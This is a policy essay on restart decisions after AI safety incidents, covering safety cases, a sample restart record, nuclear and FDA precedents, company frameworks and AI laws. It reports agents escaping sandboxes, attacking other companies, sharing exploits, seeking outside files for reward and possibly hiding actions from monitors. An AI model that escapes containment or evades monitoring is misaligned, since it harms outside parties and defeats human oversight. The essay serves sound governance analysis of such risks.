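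There is good evidence that OpenAI did real work on containment. The work was costly and produced specific findings, one of which the Brotli developers confirmed. The September incident doesn't show that the August repairs were useless. OpenAI contained it and stopped training widely, whereas in July its agents had spent days attacking other companies. It is also unclear whether the escape involved any of the work that restarted in August.

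There is much less evidence that each restart was justified. In July and again in September, a model reached the internet through a weakness that the previous repairs had left open, so the repairs had not done enough about models looking for such weaknesses. Astra's results with the planted targets suggest progress on this, but the trouble with GPT-6.1 suggests that the progress was fragile. OpenAI could have been sincere and still set too low a standard for restarting, like the manager in the earlier calculation who counts only a fifth of the harm. The public record contains too little about that standard to rule this out.

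### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier RL continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which here would be further training. Like the 30-minute limit on alerts, the rule would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

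A safety case for an RL run might mainly claim that the agents will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it: agents rarely try to escape, those that try rarely succeed, and when one does escape, monitors usually stop it before it does harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. Tests with planted targets can help estimate how often agents try to escape, attempted break-outs can help estimate how often they would succeed, and drills with the monitors and on-call staff can help estimate how often they would be stopped in time.

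Writing the argument out shows where it could fail. Suppose that 1% of agents try to escape, 5% of those get out, and the monitors miss 10% of those. If the three chances are independent, the probability that any one agent escapes unnoticed is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

Across 1,200 agents, the chance of at least one such escape is about 6%. But an agent able to break out of a sandbox may also be able to deceive the monitor. If every agent that got out could hide its actions, the chance would rise to 1 in 2,000 for each agent and about 45% for the group. These numbers are invented, but METR and Redwood did find an exploit that could hide hundreds of actions, the kind of flaw that would make the layers fail together. Agents that share what they learn, as they did in July, would increase the risk further.

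RL also makes a safety case go out of date, because the model keeps changing during training. A claim that was true when the run started may be false a week later. A useful case therefore needs an expiry date and conditions for reopening it sooner, such as a jump in the model's hacking ability or a rise in its attempts to get around restrictions.

The greatest weakness of safety cases is that people write them to support a decision they have already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found it full of errors and concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Such a safety case is worse than none, because managers who might otherwise have worried take comfort from it.

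A developer can reduce this risk by giving the safety case to a reviewer whose job is to find flaws in it and who can refuse the restart. Otherwise, the requirement may only produce longer announcements. Press reports of the restart on 1 October describe tests, repairs and new restrictions but do not mention a safety case.

### A one-page restart record

A restart record can be much shorter than a safety case and point to it for the details. The project should fill in the criteria before the repair begins, and the restart authority should sign the record before anyone restarts the system. Refused requests belong in the same file as approved ones, because the restart authority should be more suspicious of a third request for the same system than of the first. The example below is invented.

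| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System and exact version | Coding agent R, checkpoint of 20 February, new training tasks |
| Trip | 3 March, 14:10: the network monitor flagged an attempt to reach an outside address |
| Earlier alarms of this kind | Two in February, both dismissed; now reopened |
| Did the stop work? | The automatic pause failed on 1 of 40 machines; staff stopped it by hand after 12 minutes; pause repaired and tested on all 40 |
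| Cause and evidence | Some tasks needed files that were available only online. Agents that got them anyway earned higher rewards. The attempts ceased when engineers removed those tasks from a trial run |
| Other causes considered | A change to the agent's instructions; the attempts continued under the old instructions |
| Repair | Impossible tasks removed, network route closed, training repeated from a checkpoint that predates the fault |
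| What the system may try next | Asking other agents for the files; a monitor now covers shared storage |
| Restart criteria, dated 5 March | No escape attempts in 300 replayed runs or 600 runs on held-out tasks; outside check of the network repair |
| Results, including failures | First repair: 4 attempts in 300 replayed runs, restart refused. Second repair: none in 300 replayed and none in 600 held-out runs |
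| Waiver | The outside check will finish on 2 April. Until then, at most 20 agents may run, with no network connection |
| Objections | The head of security would wait for the outside check; reasons attached |
| Decision | Approved on 24 March by the head of technical safety, who has no responsibility for the schedule; requested by the project lead |
| What stops it again | One attempt to reach an outside address, or any failure of the pause |
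| Expiry | 7 April, or sooner if the agent's score on hacking tests rises by more than 10% |
| Who receives this page | The board's safety committee and the outside reviewer, before the restart |

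## Rules that take the restart decision away from the project

Even a careful restart record leaves the decision with the company that wants to run the system. The person who signs the record may not be responsible for the schedule, but works for the same company as the people who are. In nuclear power and drug testing, the operator can't restart after the most serious stops until a regulator agrees.

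Their rules answer four questions that are worth asking of any AI rule:

1. What counts as a trip?
2. Does a trip require a stop?
3. What must the operator show before restarting?
4. Who outside the organisation has to approve the restart?

### When a reactor exceeds a safety limit

The licence of a US nuclear plant contains technical specifications, the detailed conditions for running the plant. The owner proposes them from its safety analysis, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can add others. The federal regulation *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) requires them to include safety limits, which are limits on important variables, such as pressure, that protect the barriers holding in radioactive material.

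If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the owner must shut it down and notify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The owner then reviews the event and records its cause and the basis for the action taken to prevent a recurrence. The plant must stay shut until the NRC authorises it to run. Restarting the plant unchanged would break this rule. The NRC could still approve a token fix if it also misunderstood the cause, but the owner would have to convince people who gain nothing from running the plant.

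The regulation requires the NRC's permission to restart only after rare events. Owners must set the automatic protection to act before the reactor reaches a safety limit, so a plant can trip many times without needing that permission. After those trips, the owner conducts a post-trip review and decides whether to restart. If the automatic protection itself doesn't work as required, the owner must take appropriate action, which may include a shutdown, and record the cause. If equipment falls below the minimum performance for safe operation, the owner can shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications already permit. The specifications also require tests and inspections, so an owner can't avoid trips by not looking for faults.

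A regulator can insist on a test that an owner would rather skip. The Union of Concerned Scientists' review of the NRC's work in 2010 describes a plant where a vital safety system on one reactor failed a routine test. The owner concluded that the identical parts on its other two reactors could not have the same problem. NRC inspectors kept challenging its reasons until it agreed to test them, and those systems failed too.

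The same review criticises the NRC for overlooking or dismissing serious problems at three other plants. At one of them, Indian Point, a liner had been leaking since at least 1993. GAO's *NRC's Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), an audit for Congress, examined three plants because of concern that some had declined badly despite the NRC's oversight. All three had shut down and needed the NRC's approval to restart. One was Salem, where breakers had failed to open 14 years earlier. Its owner had to deal with many long-standing safety problems before the NRC would let it restart. The approval requirement did block a restart, but only after the plant had been allowed to deteriorate for years.

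### When the FDA puts a trial on hold

A clinical hold is an FDA order to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend one under way, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). During a hold, the sponsor (usually the company developing the drug) can't recruit new patients. Patients already in the trial come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. An AI rule might need a similar exception, because cutting off a model that a hospital relies on could also hurt people.

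To restart the trial, the sponsor must answer every deficiency in the hold letter in writing. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to lift the hold or keep it, and must give its reasons. Only a division director or acting division director can make that decision, and they can't delegate it. A new trial can generally begin 30 days after the application if the FDA raises no objection, but a trial on hold can't resume until the FDA tells the sponsor that it may, even if the FDA's 30 days have passed.

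The FDA can also stop a trial over a flaw in its plan, before anyone has measured the danger or been hurt. Its example is a trial that would dose all the participants at once with a product that has a high potential for unpredictable acute reactions. An AI regulator with the same power would not have needed a capability threshold to refuse OpenAI's restart of 7 July. It could have refused because many of the tasks were still impossible to complete honestly and no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning.

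These rules delay restarts. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, while a review on the FDA's timetable could take 30 days from when the company submitted a complete answer. To decide much faster, a regulator would need people who already knew the company's systems.

### What company frameworks promise

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 54% overall, so the companies could improve considerably by adopting practices their peers already use.

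Stelling and colleagues judge pausing policies against an if-then rule. If a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level, and a company that can't achieve that protection must pause development or deployment until it can. Most of the twelve frameworks they scored use much vaguer phrases for pausing, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

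The scores measure companies' written policies, and a company can behave better or worse than its policies. For example, OpenAI paused training in September because of an escape, although the thresholds in its framework concern a model's capabilities.

If a model reaches the Critical capability threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard could mean only writing down what it has to achieve, so the halt might end before anyone had built it. Another passage closes part of this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but company leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

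The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit publicly that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for this clause applies to misuse but not to loss of control. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, withholding the same help protects fewer people. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to escape, and the clause makes no exception for safeguards against a misaligned model.

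In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Most of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model and described the required safeguards in the same post. The company itself had determined that the tripwire had been triggered, written the criteria and judged whether Astra met them. It had apparently not published a revised framework by early December.

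OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of 18 November on research, internal use and release, describes a shutdown system called Control Room. OpenAI says the system can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. It runs in the infrastructure that serves the models, so research teams don't have to build their own off switches. This takes some control over stopping away from the project, but OpenAI still decides whether to restart.

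By contrast, Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether a dangerous test result stops development could therefore depend on how far ahead Anthropic is at the time. SaferAI's 34% rating of Anthropic predates this version.

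### AI laws and pledges in December 2026

The EU AI Act comes closest to providing an outside restart authority. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

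These powers mainly concern models on the market. The Act largely exempts research and development before release, so the Commission probably could not have stopped work on the research model that broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI never intended to release. The Act's code of practice also covers development before release. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and Stelling and colleagues note that they must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. But signing is voluntary, and each company judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

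California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law could discourage firm commitments, because a developer that never promised to pause can't be fined for breaking that promise.

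If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. That makes a convenient revision easier to spot, but a company could change its pause clause, restart the system and publish its justification three weeks later. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but it doesn't let the state order a stop or refuse a restart.

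It also matters which document the law applies to. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU code. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If the halt at Critical is one of those practices, OpenAI could argue that ignoring it would not violate the law.

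New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor shifted the law towards requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, much like California's law.

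President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could all help a company make better restart decisions, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The pledges to host outside evaluators are also voluntary. Amodei's first essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that safety work needed time to keep up with new capabilities. Anthropic committed at the time to embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wrote in November that they had begun work. OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators inside a company can see much more than METR and Redwood could in their short visits. They can advise against a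 restart, but they have no announced power to refuse one.

| Rule | Defines the trip | Requires a stop | Sets restart criteria | Outside restart authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor safety limits | Yes | Yes | Cause found and corrected | NRC |
| US clinical holds | FDA decides case by case | Yes | Every deficiency answered | FDA |
| OpenAI's framework | Critical capability | Yes, for development | Safeguards that OpenAI specifies | None |
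| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic judges the risk | Not without a significant lead | Left to Anthropic | None |
| EU AI Act | Serious concern about systemic risk | If the Commission orders it | Case by case | Commission, for the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Left to the developer | Only if the developer's framework does | Left to the developer | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Left largely to the developer | No general power to order one | Left largely to the developer | None |
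| White House accord | No | No | No | None |
| Embedded evaluators | No | No | No | None; they advise |

As of December 2026, no AI rule in the table requires a training run to stop and stay stopped until a regulator approves the restart, as the NRC requires for a reactor that exceeds a safety limit.

### The case against binding rules

The most common objection is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Suppose that restarting now carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and waiting would cut it to 1%. But if the company waits, there is a 20% chance that a rival with a 10% risk takes the lead. The overall risk from waiting is then

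0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

which is worse than restarting. In this invented example, waiting pays only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 11%.

The calculation is sound, but every company can use it. Each is likely to see itself as the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will stop. It is also a weak argument against short stops, because a company with a three-month lead can pause for two weeks and still be ahead.

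Long stops have drawbacks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. He now calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first.

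A stronger objection is that companies and legislators have to set thresholds before anyone has seen the danger, and may choose the wrong ones. Most of the frameworks in SaferAI's assessment scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, and a law that copied their lists of dangers would have the same gap. A bad threshold can take years to change once it is in law.

A binding rule can also make people less willing to find danger. If every trip might stop a training run for a month, a team has a reason to choose easy tests, set the alarm level high or put off testing until after a deadline. Under the earlier formula, detection multiplied by response, the project with the excellent detector and the poor response removed 9% of hazards. If a binding rule raises its response rate to 90% but easier tests cut detection to 30%, the project removes 27%. It would remove fewer hazards than before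 only if detection fell below 10%.

That result depends on the company responding very poorly to trips before the rule. If a company already responds well to 80% of trips, a rule that raises this to 90% does harm if detection falls by more than a ninth. Binding rules therefore do the most good at companies that would otherwise ignore their alarms, and a regulator can't easily tell in advance which companies those are.

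### Why a promise that can change may not hold

A company commits to pausing before it has anything to lose by doing so, and has a great deal to lose by the time it must decide whether to keep the commitment. If it can revise the commitment at that point, the commitment is mostly a prediction of what the company will want to do.

SaferAI found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have changed its rules for good reason after learning something, but without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did that or just weakened its commitments. Anthropic did make its February revision public.

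The best evidence against such rules is that companies stopped work in 2026 without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will postpone it again if security and safety are still inadequate in January. The companies' discretion allowed these stops, including some that no framework would have triggered, but it also allowed the restart of 7 July.

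Outsiders have little way to check such decisions. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The one partial check is Anthropic's 26 October filing for its stock market listing, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which makes it more likely that Anthropic really moved the date.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi raises a problem with relying on good companies to set an example. He thinks Anthropic's standard is still far too low, and that by racing to stay ahead it encourages others to race too. If he is right, the lead that supposedly justifies skipping a pause also helps make pausing dangerous.

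Binding rules can still allow thresholds to change. The NRC or a plant's owner can propose amending a licence at any time. But an owner can't respond to a safety-limit violation by quietly rewriting the limit, because the NRC would still have to authorise the restart. An AI law could likewise let developers improve their thresholds while requiring them to resolve any open trip under the old wording.

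### Graded responses

The reactor regulation shows how a rule can be strict without making every alarm expensive. An AI version might have three levels:

| Trip | Response | Who approves the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as an agent opening a file without permission inside its sandbox | Continue under a remedy written in advance | The project, with a record |
| Serious, such as a monitor or automatic pause that fails to work | Stop the affected work and find the cause | Someone in the company but outside the project |
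| Severe, such as an agent reaching outside systems or a model crossing a Critical threshold | Stop all related work and notify the regulator | The regulator |

This answers the worry about dull tripwires well, at least for minor trips, because a team that expects to lose only an hour has little reason to hide an alarm. It also keeps the regulator from being overwhelmed by false alarms.

This is a much weaker answer for severe trips. A team that wants to avoid a month's stop may be tempted to manipulate the rating instead of the alarm, by calling a severe event only serious. OpenAI rated the actions that its safeguards missed in the replayed sessions as low severity, and nobody outside the company could check those ratings. The regulator would need to see a sample of the lower-rated trips, and the definition of a severe trip should depend on what the system tried to do as well as on the damage.

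### Protected reporting

Staff know about tests that a project never ran, which incident logs don't record. California's law protects employees who report certain catastrophic dangers or violations, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices agents using a message board may not be covered.

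OpenAI's framework is broader on paper because it lets any employee raise a concern about a possible violation and request a summary of test results and of the safety group's advice to leadership, with limits for sensitive information. But the company investigates those concerns itself.

Reporting is probably the best defence against deliberately weak tests, because a manager who orders one has to rely on several people keeping quiet. It doesn't help when the whole team believes the test is adequate. It also doesn't address competition from rivals, and it only works if whoever receives the report can stop the system. A report to the NRC can lead to an inspection and a shutdown. But if an employee at an AI company reports to a state that can't stop a training run, the result may be an investigation, and possibly a fine, long after the restart.

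### Coordinated pauses

A pause that applies to every leading company addresses the fear of falling behind. In the earlier example, if a shared rule cut a careless rival's chance of taking the lead from 20% to 5%, the risk from waiting would fall from 2.8% to 1.45%, making waiting safer than restarting.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now favour rules of roughly this kind. In his November essay, Amodei proposes that authorities be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk or falls short of the safety standard for its capabilities. According to Mynavi News, he also wants companies to wait roughly 60 to 90 days, or longer if the responsible agency extends the period, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Under the shared standards that OpenAI proposed the same day, developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards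 before crossing each new capability threshold. The first test would be whether people can monitor the model well enough.

Amodei's proposal, still an outline for legislation, would give an outside body the power to keep a system switched off, which is the main thing the US measures lack. A voluntary agreement is a weaker substitute because any member can make it fail. Tech Trenches recalls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as a promise the company would never have to keep. A law can remove the excuse that rivals have not slowed down for companies in its jurisdiction.

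A mandatory wait in the US could let foreign rivals catch up. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a rule delayed every US generation by 90 days and no Chinese one, it would use up that lead in two to four generations. The real loss would be smaller, since companies can do other useful work while they wait, and Chinese developers that learn from US models would slow down too. Even so, occasional long stops after severe trips seem less likely to erase the US lead than a long wait after every model. To require more than occasional stops, the US would need an agreement with China and some way to check that both sides were keeping it.

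Some critics want to remove the restart decision altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A permanent ban has no restart criteria for managers to bend. But someone would still have to test whether a model was too powerful to control, and a company facing a permanent ban would have even more reason to make sure the test came back negative.
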